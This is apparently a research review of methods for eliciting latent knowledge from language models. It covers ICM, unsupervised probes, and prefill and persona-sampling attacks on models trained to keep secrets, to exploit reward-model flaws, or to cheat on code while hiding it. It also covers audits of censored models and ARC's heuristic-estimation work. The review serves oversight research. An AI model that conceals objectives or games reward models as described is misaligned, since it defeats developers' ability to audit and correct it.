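The blog-post task, guessing an author's gender, comes closest to that problem because people are bad at it but the right answers are on record. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test questions, compared with about 80% for ICM. However, people's guesses on this task may be mostly noise. The dangerous case for ELK is a question on which people firmly hold a mistaken belief that the model also represents.

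ICM fails when the wanted concept isn't salient to the model. The researchers built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, labeled that one better, and told the model only to judge which was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The test was deliberately unfair, since no judge could have guessed the preference, but it shows that ICM returns whichever concept is salient to the model for the task, which may or may not be the truth, depending on the model and the question.

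The researchers also tried ICM at the scale of a commercial system. They used a variant of it to label 5,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, then used the labels to train a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn from the scores. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained against this reward model did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. Another reward model judged the replies, so the result concerns how good they seem. It is useful evidence that label-free training can work in production, but not that it uncovers facts people can't check.

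### How much the search contributes

A re-test suggests that much simpler methods get most of the benefit. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) first showed the model a few example questions with random labels. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy when prompted with correct labels, presumably because the examples made the task and its format clear. Next, they bootstrapped, using the model's answers from one round as the examples in the next and removing contradictions between rounds. This closed 83–100% of the gap, and 91–99% when they fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels.

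Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems in the original results:

- On TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule came from the answer key. Answers to the same question had to share a label if their true labels matched. For the question of which is the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the rule tied together London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that recognised one of these as plainly false would get the rest right for free.
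- On the blog posts, the model was already about 75% accurate when asked directly, and about 78% accurate with correct labels. Most of its advantage over people was therefore available without any elicitation method.
- They could not reproduce ICM's results on two datasets with the published code and settings, and other researchers told them of similar trouble.
- ICM's cost grows with the square of the number of questions. Labelling 256 questions with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

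When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 points. The label-free methods they tested improved less, in most cases not at all, and some fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at this size. A larger set of correct labels probably teaches the model something new, which elicitation cannot do.

For a funder, these results are mixed. Label-free elicitation costs little and works surprisingly well on ordinary tasks. But if random labels get a method more than halfway to the ceiling, the benchmark can't show whether a more sophisticated method finds the truth any better.

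*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that debate, bootstrapping and ICM all work by making a model's answers more coherent, meaning more probable when the pretrained model evaluates them together. Of the many ways to fit a small set of labels, this favours the ones the pretrained model rates most probable, which guards against fitting accidents in the data. But those probabilities come largely from what people have written, so a widespread misconception can also be coherent. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect their own techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge. If the theory is right about debate, moving money from debate to ICM would not avoid this weakness.

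### Tests with the convenient conditions removed

Most of these experiments used data with equal numbers of true and false examples, no feature more salient than truth, and a definite answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Shrivastava's, removed each condition in turn. They tested bootstrapped prompting, CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

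They also tried two ways to improve on these. A hybrid probe minimizes the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. The hard questions are meant to supply the candidate concepts, and the easy labels are meant to rule out the wrong ones. An ensemble adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components, in case one of the less salient ones tracks truth. How each probe is counted depends either on whether it agrees with the majority so far or on how well it does on the easy questions.

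The first tests extended the distractor experiments of Farquhar and colleagues to a wider range of methods. For each GSM8K problem, the researchers gave one of two solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature, and the model had to identify the correct solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached the same answer as one of the solutions. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and within 2 when they changed its tense. This ordering fits the idea that salience determines the outcome, since a professor's opinion bears on which answer to expect and the tense of a sentence doesn't. However, the researchers inferred salience from the loss of accuracy and did not measure it separately.

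Existing datasets caused problems even with nothing added to them. LIAR consists of political claims from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method mostly sorted the claims by political leaning when the prompt asked whether a claim was left-wing, and every method except the ensembles of principal components still sorted them that way when the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, may not know whether many of these claims are true, in which case no method could have recovered the answer. Even so, a user who asked which claims were correct would have had them sorted by political leaning, with no sign of the error.

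A similar thing happened with comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but all the methods except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

The second group of tests changed the balance of the training data. In one, methods had to spot malicious sequences of ten shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. When most training examples were safe, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Only the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B did better, at 0.87. That probe is trained on comparisons of numbers, not on the commands, so the balance of the commands can't affect it. It is surprising that it transfers to computer security at all. On the 8-billion-parameter model, though, the same probe scored only 0.67, while CCS with balanced data scored 0.75.

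A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A probe may have benefited from the resulting difference in style, so the 0.87 result needs to be confirmed on other data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that label-free methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

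For the third group, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give right solutions a high score, wrong ones a low score, and opinions something in between. To measure this, they calculated what share of the variance in scores came from the maths. The figure is close to 100% if every opinion gets the same middling score, and 50% if opinions and solutions have the same spread. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS had largely learned to tell maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal opinions as correct. A probe trained with labels that included "uncertain" did well, so the activations contain the information that the other methods failed to extract.

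### What held up

Some results were encouraging. PCA, like CCS, still worked when the training set contained only incorrect solutions. The ensembles of principal components avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR, which suggests that a direction for factual correctness existed but was not the most salient one. They did not help in this way on the news comments. Hybrids and ensembles sometimes did better than the older methods, but none was reliable across all the tests. Cluster normalisation, which had corrected CCS's failure when the word "Banana" was added, made no appreciable difference when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

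These tests used only Llama 3.1 models, which had to give a verdict without first reasoning in writing, and newer systems may do better. The tests included no method that fine-tunes the model, so the results don't cover ICM with fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. The mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that the contrast between the two subjects was itself a distraction. Most importantly, none of the models was trying to conceal anything, and a model that interfered with the method could only make the results worse.

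### Failure without warning

An elicitation method fails silently when its answers are wrong and the user can't observe any sign of it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Nobody can build a test set of such cases, so the developers would test the method on ordinary benchmarks, where it would do well, and discover that it was inadequate only after something had gone badly wrong.

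The attempt to reproduce ICM shows how this could happen. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before it finished a batch of 256 questions. Shrivastava and colleagues could see the collapse because they had the answers. They could have stopped at the peak and reported a good result, but as they rightly point out, a real user wouldn't know where the peak was.

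Disagreement between methods is a more informative sign of failure than low confidence, inconsistency or poor results on easy questions. A method that marks every liberal opinion as correct is both confident and consistent, and an easy-to-hard probe is accurate on easy questions by design. On LIAR, CCS and an ensemble of principal components gave different answers, so anyone who ran both would have known that at least one was wrong. This comparison needs no labels, but it doesn't show which method to trust, and it won't catch mistakes caused by a weakness the methods share.

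As a remedy, Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in real use. Extra people could take on this work fairly quickly. It needs modest computing power, and three of the five researchers on the stress tests were at MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, both of which bring new people into the field. But the researchers warn that a method could pass all of their tests and still fail on a real task.

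## Recovering knowledge a model has been trained to withhold

The models in Canavan and colleagues' tests were not concealing anything. Mallen and colleagues' quirky models gave wrong answers for Bob, but they had not been trained to resist questioning. Models that conceal what they know are harder to study, because researchers can score an attempt to uncover a secret only if they already know it. Since 2025, several groups have therefore trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it.

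### A word the model never states

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) based their test on Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open chat model from Google, each with its own secret noun, such as "smile". In the training conversations, the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrong or asks for more. The secret word never appears in these conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The model also learns never to state the word, even when a user guesses right.

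The researchers read the activations with two tools. The first, the logit lens, borrows the last step of the model's own computation. To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix *W* that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens does the same to an activation *h* from an earlier layer:

softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)),

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the "smile" model gave hints, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. The researchers read layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole response, and ignored tokens that the model had written. They had picked that layer because the secret often surfaced there, which an auditor without the answers could not have done.

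The second tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a separate network that breaks an activation into a few parts, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It computes a much longer vector *f* and rebuilds *h* from it:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), *h* ≈ *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries of *f* at zero, so the SAE rebuilds each activation from a handful of entries, called features. Researchers label a feature by the tokens or texts that activate it. The SAE in this study had about 16,000 features, and one that corresponded to "smile" was strongly active throughout the "smile" model's response.

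The table gives the share of models whose word each method found at least once in ten prompts, and the share of single attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Found in ten prompts | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Ask with adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Start the reply with "My secret word is", no game played | 15% | 2% |
| The same after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
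| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, top guess | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, top five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Both tools beat direct questions, but neither beat a second model that guessed the secret from the first model's hints. The logit lens's 75% depends on up to 50 candidate words per model, while the guessing model had ten. Cywiński and colleagues discount the guessing method because a model with a hidden objective would not give hints about it. That objection is fair, but a model that gives no hints may also be less likely to represent its secret while it answers.

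### Three secrets and an auditor

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an overlapping group, tested this on three families of models trained to keep secrets. One plays Taboo with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". Another, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction such as "reply as a telegram" in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and follows it without revealing it. The third answers as though the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. It learned this from 500 questions whose answers depend on gender, such as how much iron the user needs.

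A smaller language model acts as the auditor. It is told what kind of secret to look for and given one prompt, one reply and the output of one elicitation method. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 rates how close each of those five guesses is in meaning to the actual instruction, and the best one counts.

Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read or change its internals. The two best black-box methods begin a message and let the model continue it. A prefill attack begins the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". User persona sampling begins the user's next message instead, on the theory that training in secrecy mainly affects what the model writes as the assistant.

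These are the auditor's scores out of 100 when the prompt demanded the secret outright:

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens tokens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens whose input vectors most resemble the activation | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Tokens matched to SAE features | 3 | 42 | 61 |
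| A reply generated with noise in the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Prefill attack | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User persona sampling | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Better prompting outperformed the white-box tools on every secret. Those tools did extract real information, but a different one worked best each time, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which tool's results to trust.

Methods that read the model's internals, such as the logit lens, worked much better when the model had to use its secret word. On ordinary requests for a hint, the logit lens raised the auditor's accuracy from 42% to 84%. When the prompt demanded the word, the model could refuse without retrieving it, which left little for these methods to detect. An auditor would therefore need a task that depends on the hidden information, and such a task is easier to find if the auditor already knows roughly what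 that information is.

Cywiński and colleagues also corrected a mistake from an earlier draft, in which they had trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations toward the secret and made the white-box tools unrealistically effective on Taboo. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data. The original 20 Taboo models had learned only from the game, so the logit lens and SAE scores on them may also be too high.

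### Decoders that answer questions about activations

The logit lens and SAEs return lists of words or features that someone has to interpret. In LatentQA, researchers train a language model to answer plain-language questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on a wide mixture of tasks and tested them on the same secret-keeping models.

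An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders. At each placeholder, after the second layer, the researchers add an activation *v* from the examined model to the oracle's own activation *h*, scaled to the same length:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The oracle then answers as it would a question about text. It learned from about a million examples in three groups: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-no questions about a text (including whether a statement is true), and exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received. Training took 90 processor-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model.

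Although the oracle was trained without activations from any model that keeps a secret, it named the Taboo word in 21% of cases and scored 59% on the encoded instruction, against 4% and 52% for the best earlier white-box tool. The 4% comes from three Taboo models, whereas Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of 20, so the two Taboo figures may not cover the same words. Taboo is still the clearest case in which reading a model's internals beat improved prompting, since user persona sampling had reached 7%. On the encoded instruction, prompting was far ahead at 97%. Adding training tasks usually helped, and the full mixture did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

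*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. The test with the encoded instruction is vulnerable to this problem because the instruction appears in the prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B could already decode some Base64 before being trained to. Taboo is a better test because the secret word never appears in the text.

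An oracle for ELK that learns from human answers to "Is this statement true?" could, like ARC's reporter, become either a direct translator or a human simulator. Training it to predict neighbouring text avoids this problem, since the right answer is the text itself and no one has to judge it, but doesn't teach it to answer questions about the world.

### A second persona that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) question the model itself in *Split Personality Training*. They train an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user, so training it cannot change what users see. The developers then switch it on and add an instruction to review the answer, and the model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail".

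To produce training examples, the researchers gave a model each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions meant to provoke a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both versions and wrote the reviews. Dietz and colleagues explain that if someone who saw only the answer could have written these reviews, the adapter would do best by imitating that person, which would make it a human simulator. Their remedy therefore requires a reviewer who knows more than the answer shows. That is easy to arrange when the flattery was provoked deliberately, but hard for a question nobody can answer.

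The method was tested on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented flaws in reward models and never to admit doing so. One invented flaw was that reward models give higher scores to answers that state countries' populations. Half of the answers under review exploited a flaw.

| Reviewer | Exploits caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secretive model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
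| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter also on while rereading the answer | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The ordinary Llama is a fairer baseline for the paper's 96% than the figure near 0% in the abstract, because it has only the answers to go on. The 0% is the share of exploits that the secretive model admitted, and that model scores 50% on the averaged measure. The gain over the ordinary Llama is about 24 points, and some of that may come from practice at reviewing, which the ordinary Llama didn't have. Accuracy also drops in the last row, where the reviewer has access to the activations exactly as the model first produced them, and this counts somewhat against the claim about reading internals.

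The wording of the reviews is more convincing. Many described the invented flaw, and some named the fictional study that supposedly documented it. No outsider could have known either detail. But the model also often listed its trained habits when the researchers switched on the adapter in an empty conversation. So the reviews may reflect what training left in the weights and reveal little about how the model arrived at a particular answer.

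Dietz and colleagues tried to separate inside knowledge from surface cues by pairing answers with the wrong instructions. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 points for a Gemma model that reviewed its own kind of answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on another model's answers, about which it could have no inside knowledge. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to latent knowledge but call the estimate approximate. When reviewing, models were also very poor at spotting invented statistics unless the training data covered them. The researchers suspect that a model can make up a number without representing it as false, in which case there would be nothing to elicit.

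### Words a model is disposed to say

Anthropic researchers developed a refinement of the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised for a general audience in July. The logit lens assumes that a direction in the activations means the same thing in every layer, and in early layers it often returns nonsense. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activation *h* would alter the final activations at the same and later positions. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts gives a matrix *J*, and the readout is

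softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)).

If *J* left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to identify what the model is generally disposed to say when it has this activation, even if it says something else in this case.

The study applied the lens to the same kind of model that Dietz and colleagues used, one that had learned to satisfy invented biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" were among the 25 strongest words at the start of its replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the model that had it.

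The second test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, its readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a comparison model's contained almost none. But those words were already prominent in the readout of an earlier version, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. The words may therefore show that the topic is available to the model rather than that it intends to deceive.

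In both tests, the researchers knew what they had planted and counted the words that matched it. On the simplest prompts, most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the secret might have overlooked "reward". A blind test would show how much the lens helps. The researchers also compared the lens with the logit lens rather than with prefill attacks or other better ways of asking.

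An advantage of the lens over the other tools for ELK is that some of its examples involve no planted knowledge. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the readout contained "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the model had begun to reply. In another case, the model received a protein only as a raw sequence, and the readout reflected the protein's biological function, which few readers could have worked out by eye. But the basic version only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss an idea that people have no word for. *J-Space*, a write-up on Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model. That tests the technique, but the results on secretive models still need an independent check.

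### The MechELK preprint

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracy claimed for a white-box method, an average of 84.7% on three benchmarks, which is 6.2 points above CCS and 9.1 above a linear probe. The method finds SAE features that distinguish the correct answer from the others and keeps those that make the correct answer more probable when strengthened. It then adds these features to the model's activations and records which answer the model gives.

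All of those steps before the last use the correct answer, which the procedure lists as an input along with the question. The method therefore measures how well one can push a model toward a known answer, and it could not run on a question whose answer nobody knows. Park and colleagues treat success as proof that the model had the knowledge. To support that, they would need to show that the same procedure fails when the target answer is wrong.

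The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text reports averages of 84.7% for MechELK, 78.5% for CCS and 75.6% for the probe, but the main results average 83.4%, 74.0% and 68.4%. The text's figures for CCS and the probe match single entries in the results. The paper also describes a fall in false positives from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, when it is 55%. These errors mostly understate the method's advantage, so they don't look like exaggeration, but they make the rest of the paper harder to trust. The paper also credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues.

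CCS's lead over the linear probe, five or six points in all six comparisons, is also odd. The probe learned from labels on 80% of each dataset, and in Burns and colleagues' tests CCS fell well short of a labelled probe. There could be an innocent reason, since CCS uses contrast pairs, which also helped Mallen and colleagues' supervised probes, and a probe with thousands of weights can overfit a benchmark of 400 scenarios. Park and colleagues don't explain the result. It is unclear whether another group has reproduced it, but reproducing it would not make the method usable without an answer key. The paper should carry no weight in a funding decision.

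### A secret that no researcher planted

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests elicitation on models that already withhold knowledge, so the researchers didn't have to plant any. Developers in China train their models not to discuss topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often respond with falsehoods but occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 such topics, selected the 100 that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and used 90 of those as the test. To check the replies, they compiled over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers.

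Better prompting worked well here too. In one method, the researchers dropped the chat formatting and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question. In another, they put 16 other questions with truthful answers before the question. Both methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and other much larger censored models. Light fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects did even better on the smaller Qwen model, raising the share of facts recovered over ten attempts per question from 26% to 73%. No method removed all the falsehoods. An SAE did not clearly help, since most of its features just reflected the words in the text.

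User persona sampling, the best method on all three planted secrets, made the Qwen3 models less honest than plain questions did. A funder who chose methods by their scores on planted secrets would have backed the wrong one. The models also detected their own false replies nearly as well as an uncensored model did when the prompt attributed those replies to another model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as this self-check on one Qwen3 model and worse on the other. The probes take less compute, which matters for monitoring. On the smaller model, they also did much better than asking it directly whether its last reply was inaccurate. That question drew more admissions of inaccuracy after truthful replies than after false ones.

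Casademunt and colleagues think several of the best techniques work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. Filling the prompt with random chat helped, almost regardless of what the chat was about. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also helped. This kind of censorship training seems to only superficially suppress knowledge that the model would otherwise state freely.

### How far a planted secret can stand in for the real problem

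An advantage of these testbeds is that a secret word gives an unambiguous score. The Gemma models also fit on one high-end processor, and the researchers released them publicly. That led to quick progress. Within about two months of the October study, Karvonen and colleagues had raised the white-box score on Taboo from 4% to 21%. Researchers also found errors quickly, as the retraining of the Taboo models shows. Much of this work again came from MATS and similar programmes, so the field could probably absorb more researchers soon. Some of the results are useful to oversight whether or not they solve ELK, because a developer who suspects a model of hiding something can try a prefill attack the same day.

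The strongest argument against these tests is that somebody already knows the secret and it can be stated in human language. A prefill attack gets the model to write the most probable continuation of "My secret is:". If people have written the truth many times, as with Tiananmen, a model without its censorship will tend to write it too. For a fact that no person has stated, the most probable continuation is whatever a person would have guessed. A model can give that answer without concealing anything, so removing its ability to conceal would not help. White-box tools might do better than prompting there, but the present tests can't show it. Even among planted secrets, success with one kind may not carry over to another, just as it did not carry over for Cooney's lie detectors.

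In a closer stand-in, researchers would train a model on raw measurements, such as protein sequences, and ask it about a property that experts can measure in a laboratory but can't judge from the data. The model might then know something that no person knew yet, and researchers could score the elicited answer against the laboratory measurement afterwards. Each question would require a laboratory test, so researchers could not iterate nearly as fast as they do with Taboo.

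## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

Even when nobody can check a model's answer, people might be able to check how the model arrived at it. ARC has worked on this idea since 2022. Its researchers want to calculate what a network does, and why, from its weights, without assuming that its behaviour in tests is typical.

### From reporters to explanations

In its 2021 report, ARC looked for a way to train an honest reporter, but every penalty it considered failed in some scenario. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed doing without the reporter. The plan starts from a set of trusted scenes in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. In all of them, the predictor forecasts a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, its position is consistent across several cameras, and it looks the same from one frame to the next.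 ARC wants an explanation of what in the predictor's computation produces this pattern.

Suppose the explanation is that the predictor models a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light into the cameras. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted video looks the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the usual explanation doesn't apply. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag such cases by detecting this change in explanation, even if no person could tell the fake from the real diamond.

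The plan avoids the human simulator because no network learns to imitate people's answers. People must still judge which scenes to trust, and if some of those scenes contained tampering that nobody had noticed, the "usual" explanation would cover tampering too.

The plan needs four things, and ARC has only part of the first:

1. A precise notion of explanation. ARC has methods that work on particular problems but no general definition.
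2. A way to find explanations for trained networks. This is a conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon in the first place, which for a neural network means training it.
3. A test of whether an explanation covers a new case. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* treats this as an open question, and nobody has yet turned the hope into a precise mathematical conjecture.
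4. A reason to think that uncovered cases are the bad ones. The support for this comes mostly from thought experiments like the robber's fake. Existing detectors, which use activations rather than explanations of this kind, gave unreliable results when Johnston and colleagues tested them.

Filan (2023), who interviewed ARC's Mark Xu about the plan, describes the first item as a step toward the third, because a formal account of heuristic reasoning might let researchers define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically. Most of ARC's published work since then is on the first two items.

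### The presumption of independence

A proof would be the most reliable explanation, but ARC does not expect to prove that a complex predictor's weights keep a diamond in place from one frame to the next. Mathematicians often make good estimates of things they can't prove, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to make that kind of reasoning precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Under this presumption, a reasoner who knows nothing about how two events are related multiplies their separate probabilities by default to estimate the probability that both happen, and revises the estimate if someone points out a connection.

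Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln *N*)², so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin primes up to *N*. Together, the connections mathematicians have since found between the two statements raise this estimate by only about 30%.

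The same reasoning can also fail completely. Applied to *x* and *x* + 1, it gives the same estimate and predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The calculation doesn't include the chance that someone will later notice a connection like this. A heuristic estimate that an AI system will almost never cause a catastrophe would have the same limitation.

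A second example, with two random quantities, shows how a correction works. Suppose *X* and *Y* each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. How often are both positive? Each is positive half the time, so the presumption of independence gives 0.25. The correlation is a known connection, and a first-order correction for it gives

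1/4 + 0.6/(2π) ≈ 0.345.

The exact answer is 1/4 + arcsin(0.6)/(2π) ≈ 0.352, so the corrected estimate is off by about 0.007. We could instead draw random pairs and count how many have two positive values. The typical error after *N* draws is √(0.352 × 0.648/*N*), so it takes about 4,800 draws to reduce it to 0.007. Adding the next correction, 0.6³/(12π), brings the estimate to 0.351, and sampling would need roughly 160,000 draws to be that accurate.

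Heuristic arguments appeal to ARC because a few terms of algebra can replace thousands of experiments, and each term corresponds to a reason for the answer. The example is unusually easy because the correlation is known and is the only connection, whereas most of the work in a trained network is finding the connections.

### What a heuristic estimator should satisfy

Christiano, Neyman and Xu define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It resembles a program that checks proofs, except that a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, while an estimator always returns a number. They propose six properties for a good one:

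- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times its estimate of *X* plus *b* times its estimate of *Y*.
- Anyone with a proof that *X* ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of *X* from falling below zero.
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- So does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If no argument connects *X* and *Y*, the estimate of *XY* is the product of the two separate estimates.

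The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, since they depend on what counts as irrelevant or as a connection. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six properties. As an example of a simple proposal that fails, they considered an estimator that takes the midpoint between a quantity's proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose *A* and *B* are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then gives ½ for each of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

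The list does not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) show why with an example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each of the twenty digits should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The true total is 78, so learning a correct fact has made the estimate slightly worse. The estimate becomes exact only when all twenty digits are known. Similarly, explaining part of a network does not always improve predictions of the whole network's behaviour.

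The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. One version of the principle, *iterated estimation*, requires that

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

In the example, the estimate is 90 before anyone works out the digit for √101, so the best guess about the estimate afterwards should also be 90. If it were 91, the estimator should have returned 91 already. The law of iterated expectations in ordinary probability theory has the same form. A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires that the estimator's errors have no expected correlation with its other estimates. Otherwise, someone could use the other estimates to correct the errors.

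These properties proved hard to use. An estimator could satisfy the first while estimating badly, by treating estimates of its own estimates as a special case. It is also hard to work out what a complicated algorithm will return for a question about itself. The researchers therefore tried a more concrete requirement, that errors average out to zero over a known range of problems and don't correlate with certain chosen predictors. But they proved that one form of this, an accurate linear estimator for the average product of correlated normal variables, is #P-hard to compute, which makes it at least as hard as counting problems that have no known efficient method. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

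After two papers, ARC had a clearer list of requirements and evidence that some of them conflict with efficient computation. Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC until January 2025, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that a formal language for all heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics. He found the prospect of creating one frightening, and reports that ARC had given that project lower priority to concentrate on neural networks.

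### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a goal that is easier to test. Neyman and colleagues call it the *matching sampling principle* in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. They conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to humans.

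ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means never assuming that a network behaves the same on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input and returns 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. A sampling method estimates that the average output is 1. Without an explanation for the pattern, a mechanistic method that starts from an estimate of 0 counts only those hundred cases, giving 100/2ⁿ. ARC is worried about models that behave well whenever someone tests them, so it wants the estimate to rise to 1 only when an explanation shows why the network returns 1 on every input.

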